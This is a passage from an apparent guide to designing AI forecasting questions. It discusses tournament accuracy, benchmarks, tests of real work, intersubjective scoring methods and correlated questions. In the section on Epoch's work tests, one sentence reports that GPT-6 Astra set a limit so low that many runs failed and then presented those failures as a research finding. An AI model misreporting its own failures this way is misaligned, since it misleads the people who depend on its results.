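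The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. They had expected faster technological progress than superforecasters on the AI tests too, but there it made their forecasts more accurate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

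Individual forecasters of both types failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions are a poor test of insight. Before launch, a designer can calculate the trend forecast for each candidate question and keep those on which some forecasters have a reason to depart from it.

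#### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a strong correlation between these accuracy scores and beliefs about risk would probably have been visible. A moderate correlation between true skill and those beliefs could still have been hidden, because scores from 38 questions, several of them closely related, depend heavily on luck. If only 20% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2), which is within two standard errors of zero. The questions also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the scores only partly measured skill at forecasting AI.

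Asking more questions would reduce the role of luck, but questions about capabilities, such as a mathematics score, still wouldn't test the main disagreement in FRI's 2023 project. The worried camp and the sceptics agreed that AI would very probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but their initial forecasts of a catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the worried camp's forecast implies a chance of about 28% once such AI exists, and the sceptics' forecast about 0.1%. Almost all of the gap is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Questions about capabilities do bear on when it arrives, which the camps also disagreed about. Timing matters because an earlier arrival leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong.

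Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI in the XPT were particularly extreme only on long-range questions, and that they overestimated how worried others were. They suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when embarrassing feedback is far away. That may be right, but the pattern also fits a coherent belief that AI will develop fairly normally until it passes some threshold and then become very dangerous. Someone who believes this should give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. Under either explanation, the short-run questions could hardly distinguish this group from the other forecasters.

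The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and some of those questions will have the same weakness. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The 2030 results should be more useful for testing whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

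Until then, accuracy on AI questions is best used to weight forecasts of similar things a little further ahead. How well forecasters learn from mistakes may matter as much as their initial accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low. A tournament can detect this difference if it repeats the same kind of question every few months, but not if it has a single deadline.

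### What benchmarks reveal about where AI is heading

In 2026, FRI's chief executive recalled that XPT participants expected AI to max out most benchmarks before long but disagreed about what impact this would have. Their expectation is consistent with the low probabilities in the table, because someone can expect AI to max out a test by 2030 and still be surprised when it does so in 2025. But the benchmark results couldn't settle the dispute, because participants who disagreed about the impact had agreed that scores would rise.

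Benchmarks have since become even easier to exhaust. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Neither test can show much further progress, so a designer who wants to track AI beyond that point needs another indicator.

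One response is to combine many benchmarks into an index, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. But a total can hide differences that matter to a decision. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The employment ministry should follow the software engineering comparison. The online platforms similarly complained that when an elaborate surrogate index moved, managers couldn't tell why and stopped trusting it.

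Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include designing graphics and planning research projects, and the graders use the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. In October 2026 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, but the shortfall was serious enough that Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

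Newer models did not change that conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including new versions of both. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's benchmark index. An organisation estimating how soon AI could replace its analysts would therefore learn little from which model leads the index.

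A ranking based on real work can also depend on which tasks the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The testers chose fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. They also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, where Lee had found its predecessor behind Fable 5.1. The employment ministry would miss this weakness if it looked only at the overall winner, which is another reason to ask about the work that a decision concerns.

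Tests of real work can also change while a long-running question is open, which makes their results harder to compare over time. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its set once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That makes sense for finding what AI still can't do, but an average over the remaining tasks will understate how much work AI has taken over.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the July update, the top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months. Some of the rise came from better software around the models, including a second AI agent that acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction.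 The leading model, Claude Fable 5, also had a budget of $150 per project, while its rivals had $50.

The top-scoring system completed only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If you count the missing projects as failures, its score falls to 14.6%. A question about whether the top score would pass 15% by July could therefore have resolved either way, depending on how it counted missing projects, and few question writers would have thought to include a rule for that.

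The organisers tried replacing the human reviewers with AI ones, which would have made threshold questions about real work much cheaper to resolve. The AI reviewers ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold, enough to turn a true score of 6.3% into nearly 19%. For now, resolving these questions still requires paying people to check the work.

### Comparing kinds of indicator

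A designer can also ask how many people use AI, how much companies spend on it, and how often it causes harm. The ratings below are rough judgments because nobody has compared all five kinds of indicator against a distant outcome.

| Indicator | Speed | Clarity | Closeness to harm or benefit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Days after a release | High, if the rules fix the test version | Low | Developers train models for the test |
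| Tests of real work | Weeks, because people grade the results | Medium | Medium | The result depends on the tasks, budget and software |
| Adoption | Months, for most surveys | Medium, because "use" can mean almost anything | Medium to high | People may use AI without gaining much |
| Spending | Quarterly, for listed companies | High for totals, lower for AI's share | Low | Money follows expectations, which can be wrong |
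| Incidents | Anywhere from hours to never | Low, when the cause is in dispute | High for harm, none for benefit | Better reporting looks like more harm |

Indicators closer to the outcome are usually more informative but leave less time to act. Suppose benchmark ability affects programmers' jobs only through real-work ability, and real-work ability affects jobs only through adoption, with a correlation of 0.7 at each step. Adoption then accounts for 49% of the variation in job losses, real-work ability for 24% and benchmark scores for 12%. The ministry would learn most by waiting for adoption figures. But if it takes three years to train a programmer, it may have to act on the weaker evidence.

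Questions about AI spending are easy to resolve, but the answers are hard to interpret. A company may build data centres because its AI is already useful or because it expects it to become so, and total spending also rises when chips become more expensive. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness because customers have to pay, which may be why superforecasters in FRI's conditional trees study rated a question about deep-learning revenue among the most informative. However, revenue doesn't indicate whether AI is becoming safer.

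Questions about AI adoption should define "use" to match the decision they inform. An office worker who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a firm that has handed its accounts to AI agents could both count as users. The second matters far more to an employment ministry, so the ministry should ask about work that AI completes without a person checking every result.

Incidents come closest to what a safety agency cares about, but they are also the most likely to produce a surrogate paradox. Suppose AI agents cause 100 serious security breaches a year and companies report 20 of them. A new law halves the breaches to 50 and raises the reporting rate to 60%, so reports rise from 20 to 30 even though harm has halved. A designer can reduce this problem by asking about events that are hard to hide, such as a hospital closing its emergency department, or by adding a question about the reporting rate.

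GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so the benchmark can no longer measure further improvement. More useful questions for the health service worried about cyberattacks would be whether an AI agent can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network, whether criminals are using such agents, and whether an attack has closed hospitals abroad. If agents break into the copy but no real attacks follow, criminals may lack access or a motive, and the service has time to repair the weaknesses found in the test. If attacks rise while agents still fail the test, the test probably leaves out something that attackers can exploit. The service should write down these interpretations before the results arrive, so that it is harder to explain away a result afterward.

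## Questions settled by people's judgments

Some questions matter to a decision but have no factual answer in time to inform it. The health service might ask how much a staff training programme would reduce the chance of an AI-run attack closing its hospitals. As with other policy forecasts, no observation can fully settle this. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, lists questions that resolve too late to help, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. Prizes can also distort forecasts of good outcomes. Forecasters who win money for correctly predicting whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth should lean towards no, because the money would be worth little to them if the answer were yes.

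A designer can still settle such questions by what a group of people judge or forecast, which is called intersubjective resolution. But it would help to first check whether the fact is impossible to establish or only expensive. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the Brier score and similar rules reward honesty as long as there is some chance, even a small one, that the organiser will check the answer. The employment ministry could collect forecasts for trials in ten occupations, then pick one at random and pay for only that trial. Because forecasters don't know which trial will count, they do best by answering all ten honestly, although the prize has to be ten times larger to keep the same expected value.

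### Asking a council to judge later

An expert council suits questions where evidence will exist but someone has to interpret it. A council can also judge whether a competent team could have built a system that nobody tried to build, as in the mathematics exam question described earlier. The organisers of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers, gave the example of a self-taught AI that plays the board game Othello at a superhuman level. Such a system was very plausibly possible by 2020, although nobody had built one.

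Councils can also compare results on two benchmarks after researchers abandon one of them, or estimate a figure that nobody publishes, such as the Chinese government's spending on training AI models. They are little help when their members will know no more than the forecasters do. For example, a council's estimate of how much extinction risk came from a training run 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's would just be another forecast.

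Forecasters who know who the judges will be may study the judges' opinions instead of the evidence. Drawing the judges for each ruling at random from a larger pool makes this harder, and publishing past rulings shows forecasters how judges apply the terms. Where a lot of money depends on the ruling, judges may also be tempted to build a good reputation and then sell one dishonest verdict. *An incentive structure for scalable trusted prediction market resolutions* proposes hiring a public company, whose shareholders would lose more from a scandal than an individual would. Its judges would put down deposits, and users could appeal. A small question set with modest prizes doesn't need all these safeguards, but it does need a date, a voting rule, a list of admissible evidence and money to pay the judges, since volunteers recruited today may lose interest by 2030.

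### How reciprocal scoring works

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe a method that needs no later ruling. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The smaller the squared gap between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. The organiser can pay the prizes as soon as the forecasts are in.

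Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the incentive as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer they can find.

The argument depends heavily on that "if". In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these numbers wins if everyone picks it, so the prize alone doesn't produce careful work. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will. If they also believe that careful work leads everyone to the same number, they will conclude that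 any other answer must lose, and that they have to do the modelling too, provided the prize is worth the effort.

Forecasters can depart from this ideal in four ways, and Karger and colleagues propose countermeasures for each.

| Temptation | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Predicting the other team's bias | Recruit people with good records on many subjects, so that nobody can assume a bias |
| Ignoring evidence the other team may not have | Use large teams whose members share what they find |
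| Settling for an easy guess | Choose people who value their reputation, require visible contributions to discussion, and reward good reasoning |
| Agreeing on answers with a friend in the other team | Keep membership anonymous, monitor the discussions, and use more than two teams |

To address the problem of private evidence, they calculate that if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. This seems optimistic, because teammates who read the same news will tend to miss the same things, and one person's discovery doesn't move a median until others accept it.

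A forecaster may even hold back evidence that the other team could find. Lehmann discusses a game in which two players win points for labelling a picture the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player is more likely to write that. The same can happen with numbers. Suppose a published model predicts 100 serious AI incidents next year and your own research points to 300. You trust both equally, so your honest forecast is 200. You would then expect other people's research to point to about 200 on average. If they also give half the weight to the published model, their honest forecasts will average 150, so 150 is a better entry than 200. If everyone expects everyone else to adjust this way, the forecasts move back towards 100 and the research is wasted.

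The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids the slide by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. It also assumes that they have some desire to be right for its own sake, which would slow the slide but not stop it. A designer can help by sharing evidence, but not forecasts, with both teams.

### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to make ten forecasts for the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and earthquakes. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, measured by squared error, and another group the same prizes for coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery. The table gives the median person's error relative to the control group's average, in units of the control group's standard deviation. Lower figures mean smaller errors.

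| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range given |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against the facts | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring produced about 95% as much improvement as scoring people against the facts, and the difference could easily be chance (p = .40). Across the whole range, it produced about two thirds as much, a statistically significant difference (p = .03).

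This is good evidence that people try harder when they have to predict a respected panel, but weaker evidence for the full method. As Lehmann notes, the participants all predicted a separate panel instead of splitting into groups that predicted each other. They may have assumed that the panel's forecasts were much closer to the truth than their own. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the facts, which gave them an incentive to be accurate that would be missing on a question nobody can ever check.

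The second experiment was closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policy options. For each option, they had to assume that the government introduced the policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same.

That wording avoids a problem with ordinary conditional questions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that next year will be a dangerous one for AI-run cyberattacks, and that legislators would require safety tests in 80% of dangerous years and 10% of calm ones. Testing would cut the chance of a major attack from 40% to 30% in a dangerous year, and from 5% to 4% in a calm one. On these assumptions, a forecaster should put the chance of an attack at 24% if legislators require testing and 8% if they don't. Testing appears to triple the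 risk, even though it reduces it in both kinds of year, because legislators mostly act when the danger is already high.

The two COVID-19 teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, since a ban on gatherings of more than ten people should save more lives than a ban on gatherings of more than 50. Both teams could also read the same epidemiological models. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit from banning only large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

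The pooled forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000. The reported total was 35% higher, at just under 379,000. That was near the 75th percentile of the forecasts, within the range the forecasters thought plausible. Their close agreement on policies did not indicate that the central estimate was too low. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, and they put the average difference at about 15%.

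Evidence for the wider family of methods is also limited. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that he could not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He mainly objects that most are too complicated for participants to understand how to earn the reward. Reciprocal scoring has less of this problem than most, because an organiser can explain it in a sentence.

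### When both teams make the same mistake

Two teams can agree closely and both be wrong. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result it went on to achieve. If the organisers had split them at random and asked each half to predict the other's median, a forecast of 2% would probably have earned an almost perfect reciprocal score, even though the same forecast has a Brier score of 0.96 against the actual result, close to the worst possible.

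In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues concede that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions, and that the problem is worst for policy questions because no fact can ever correct them. They propose keeping intersubjective questions tied to factual ones. One method, "shadowing", pairs every factual question that resolves slowly with a question that resolves quickly. For example, forecasters might estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and also predict the other team's median answer, then learn within days how accurate that prediction was. For policy questions, teams would start from forecasts and arguments that had already done well in factual tournaments. They would also predict each other's estimates at every branch of a conditional tree, to show where they disagree.

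Karger and colleagues expect people's forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly over long horizons when they know they will get quick feedback, but nobody has tested this. A quick score also can't reveal a shared error by itself. Factual questions on the same subject that resolve soon guard against this. For example, the superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks are a reason to give less weight to their agreement about later AI capabilities.

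Choosing teams that think differently also helps. If AI researchers and superforecasters each state their own beliefs and predict the other group's median, a reader can see whether the groups disagree about AI or merely misunderstand each other. But a forecaster who knows a team's views will predict those views, so the organiser should not treat these predictions as the forecaster's own opinion.

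### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Another approach is to resolve a question with a later forecast from better-informed people. Sempere describes chains in which people predict the probability that another group will give in a year's time. These questions resolve on schedule, but he warns that they add layers of indirection and more work for the organiser.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market around the same idea. People forecast one at a time and can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. Most participants then receive a payment that depends on how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them did. If the final forecast is r, a forecast of q earns

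S(q) = r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q),

and the payment is the participant's S minus the previous person's. Suppose you raise a forecast from 20% to 40%. With natural logarithms, you gain 0.20 if the market closes at 50% and lose 0.04 if it closes at 25%.

The final forecaster can stand in for the truth because they have seen everyone else's forecast and have some information of their own. Someone who forecasts just before them could mislead them, so the last few participants receive a flat fee instead. The influence of earlier participants fades as others add independent evidence. If everyone repeats the first number, nobody comes closer to the final forecast than the person before, so the payments are zero.

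This requires many people. If the market has a 5% chance of closing after each forecast and the last ten participants get a flat fee, a forecaster has only a 60% chance of being paid according to their forecast. Lowering the chance of closing to 1% raises that to 90%, but the market then needs 100 forecasters on average.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes rational participants who share the same starting beliefs and whose evidence is independent once you know the truth. But people who forecast AI often read the same announcements and commentary. If a misleading one reaches all of them, later forecasters may be no better informed than earlier ones. Metaculus' *self resolving question methods* raises a similar worry about questions that settle once forecasters become sufficiently certain,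 since their confidence may only be reinforcing itself. For now, a self-resolving market is better as an experiment alongside other methods than as the only source for a decision.

### The LEAP progress question

In 2025, FRI put an intersubjective question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow".

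FRI first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, giving rapid progress a 23% chance. But the share of people who will choose a scenario is not the same as the chance that it will happen, just as a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

A panelist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. Her expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. FRI scored answers by squared error, which makes 36% her best answer even though she is sure the actual share will be close to 90% or 20%. If FRI had used absolute error instead, her best answer would have been 20%.

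Working backwards is even less reliable. The same answer of 23% fits very different beliefs, depending on what the person expects of the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Belief in rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

FRI's original wording was correct only for someone who expected a unanimous and correct panel. Critics also doubted that all participants had answered the question FRI asked. The descriptions were more than three pages long and ended without a reminder of the question, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. If others made the same mistake, the average mixes probabilities with predicted shares, and no later calculation can separate them.

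The critics also objected that a scenario can be the "best match" without coming true, since people who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes still have to choose it. They added that people read the descriptions very differently. One critic called even the slow scenario extremely aggressive, while an FRI researcher reported that some people thought AI had already reached it. Panelists in 2030 may disagree in the same way, which would make their choices harder to predict and interpret.

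FRI accepted the criticism of its wording and changed the report and the announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people may dispute in 2030 which scenario came true, and that a panel vote at least allows FRI to score the forecasts. They also argued that the vote limits the influence of a stubborn person who would call progress rapid whatever happened. They added that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, because those rested on several pieces of evidence.

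The defence justifies including a question that FRI can score, but not leaving out the direct one. A person who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may be unsure about AI, or may think that panelists will choose at random. One critic suggested also asking for the person's own probability, without scoring it, and for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The panelist in the example would answer 23% to both, because she expects the majority to be right whether or not "rapid" is correct. If she thought the majority had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, her second answer would rise to 28%, and the gap would reflect how far she trusted the panel.

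### When to include such a question, and how to label it

An intersubjective question belongs in a set if its answer could change a decision and nobody can affordably settle it with facts in time, even through a random check. The health service's question about staff training qualifies if a large enough estimated benefit would persuade the service to pay for the programme. A question about next year's benchmark scores doesn't qualify, because the scores will settle it.

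The best method depends on why the fact is missing. A council is best when evidence will appear but will need interpreting. Reciprocal scoring suits questions about outcomes decades away and the effects of policies, as long as the set also contains factual questions on the same subject that resolve soon. In both cases, the designer should ask forecasters for their own belief first and the group's judgment second, with a short example of how the two can differ. Asking a few trial participants to explain in their own words what their number means would probably have caught the LEAP problem.

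The label should state whose judgment the number predicts, and readers should see it wherever they see the number.

| Method | Misleading label | Accurate label |
|---|---|---|
| Later panel vote | Experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress | On average, experts expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030 |
| Expert council | There is a 30% chance that AI can do the job | Forecasters see a 30% chance that the council will rule that AI can do the job |
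| Reciprocal scoring | Training would halve the risk | Forecasters rewarded for predicting another team's median estimate that training would halve the risk |
| Self-resolving market | The market puts the risk at 8% | The last forecast was 8%, in a market that never checks the outcome |

Results tables should also list reciprocal scores in a separate column, because averaging them with Brier scores would reward forecasters for agreeing with one another as if they had been right about the world. If a headline has no room for the accurate label, it should give the forecasters' directly stated beliefs instead.

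## Counting how much independent evidence a set holds

The answer to one question may mostly repeat what other answers in the set have already revealed. This is especially likely with AI questions, because a few factors affect most of them. The leading companies train their models on similar chips, so a shortage would delay most of these companies at once. They also draw on the same pool of investment, which affects research, data centres and sales together. And since a handful of companies set most of the records, one release can resolve many questions. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on tests of mathematics, unfamiliar games and hacking, so its launch alone could have settled three questions that look unrelated. Bosse and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions, but this method misses questions that are worded differently and share a cause.

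When the questions in a set are dependent, they give a tournament organiser less evidence about who forecasts well and a decision-maker less evidence about the future. A set can have one of these problems severely and the other hardly at all. For example, ten indicators of AI progress may let a ministry measure that progress precisely but provide little evidence about which forecaster to trust.

### How many independent questions a ranking needs

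The first section compared forecasts of 70% and 60% for events that happen 70% of the time. The better forecaster gains an average of 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√n. The expected gain equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n is about 320. It equals two standard errors when n is about 340.

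For any true probability p and mistaken forecast q, the expected gain is (p − q)² and its standard deviation is 2|p − q|√(p(1 − p)), so

n = 1.96² × 4p(1 − p) ÷ (p − q)².

Halving the error to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. When the truth is 70%, detecting an error of 20 points takes about 80 questions, and detecting an error of 5 points takes about 1,300. These numbers are optimistic because they only bring the expected gain up to the detection threshold, and the actual gain will fall below it by chance half the time. An organiser needs about 660 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point error.

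The result is similar when the true probabilities vary. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post by a Metaculus employee, simulates questions with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and compares a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contain random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half as much random error did so about 24% of the time.

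A participant in the Good Judgment Project suggests in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that separating skill from luck takes on the order of 100 questions. That is reasonable when the differences in skill are large. If the true probability is 70%, the expected gain over 100 questions reaches the threshold for telling them apart when the error is about 18 points.

The simulation's author said that a difference too small to show up in 100 questions still matters if it reflects a consistent error of 10 points. An error of that size could change whether the health service buys its backup. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* offers a statistical test that tracks the average difference as questions resolve, without assuming a particular distribution of forecasts or outcomes. An organiser could use it to stop early if the difference turns out to be large, but no test can provide evidence that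 the questions don't contain.

### The effective number of questions

All of these figures assume independent questions. To see what dependence costs, let each question's score difference between the two forecasters have variance σ², and let every pair of differences have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average over m independent questions would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision:

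effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Forty questions with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3 independent questions (40/12.7). The standard error of the average gain is then about 0.052, about five times the 0.01 gain that the organiser hopes to detect.

A correlation of 0.3 between two questions is easy to reach. If two events are each 70% likely and have this correlation, the second has a 79% chance if the first happens and a 49% chance if it doesn't. Many pairs of questions about AI capabilities are probably at least that correlated.

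| Correlation | 10 questions | 40 questions | 200 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 200 | None |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 22 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of questions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. An organiser who needs 320 effective questions therefore needs an average correlation below about 0.003, however many questions the set contains.

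The formula uses the correlation between score differences, which can differ from the correlation between outcomes. With the Brier score, the two are equal if the same forecaster gives the higher probability on both questions. If each forecaster is higher on one question, the two correlations have opposite signs, because a shared surprise helps each forecaster once. This rarely lowers the overall correlation in a set of AI questions, because someone who expects fast progress will give higher probabilities on nearly all the questions about progress. Rewording half of them as "Will AI fail to…?" doesn't change the correlation between score differences, since it reverses both the forecasts and the outcomes.

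Organisers also struggle to measure ρ. A single tournament contains each shared surprise only once, so they can't tell from its results how often such surprises happen. Calculating the effective number for several plausible correlations is safer than relying on one estimate. When the effective number is as low as three, the usual significance test becomes unreliable, because it assumes that many independent chance effects average out.

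### Why prizes reward extreme forecasts

Most contests give prizes only to the top few forecasters, which tempts people to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

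Forecasters have less incentive to distort their forecasts as a set of independent questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of five numerical questions in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

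Shared causes remove that protection. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone secretly tosses a coin before the contest. If it lands heads, every question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Forecasters can't see the coin, so the honest forecast is 50% on every question. One rival bets on heads by always forecasting two-thirds, and another bets on tails by always forecasting one-third.

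If the questions were independent and each had a 50% chance of resolving yes, the honest forecaster would get the best log score about 73% of the time with 40 questions and 91% of the time with 100. With the hidden coin, which gives the outcomes a correlation of only 0.11, she would win only 14% of the time with 40 questions and 4% with 100. Adding questions lowers her chances because it makes the rival who guessed the coin correctly more likely to finish first.

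In an AI tournament, the hidden coin could be whether a new training method works. A contestant who gives the method a 30% chance could answer every question as if it were certain to work. She would probably do badly, but would have roughly a 30% chance of finishing near the top. In a large field, honest forecasts may give her a far smaller chance of that.

Some contestants do plan their entries this way. Witkowski and colleagues describe how the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest modelled his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. The Good Judgment Project gave the title of superforecaster to its top 2% of forecasters, so the title can have the same effect as a cash prize.

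Shared causes can also mislead an organiser even when there is no prize. If a company tests many AI models on one set of questions, the winner may be the model whose bias happened to match events. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets, since their forecasts often contradict one another. The number of competitors also matters, and *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) questions the assumption that the winner of a large tournament is probably one of its most accurate forecasters.

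Exaggeration isn't always harmful if you only want the crowd's average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which the simple average of distorted contest forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. But they note that some other methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice, and those methods can use honest reports to their advantage.

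The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to their score, which keeps honest forecasting the best strategy however strongly the questions depend on each other. This means making many small payments, which attract less attention than one large prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best, so an organiser who wants a single winner has to choose partly at random. They propose a lottery in which better scores give a better chance of winning, and show how to use it with correlated questions. A second version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It identifies the best forecaster more reliably as questions accumulate, but it requires that learning one answer wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others, which is plainly false for most sets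 of AI questions.

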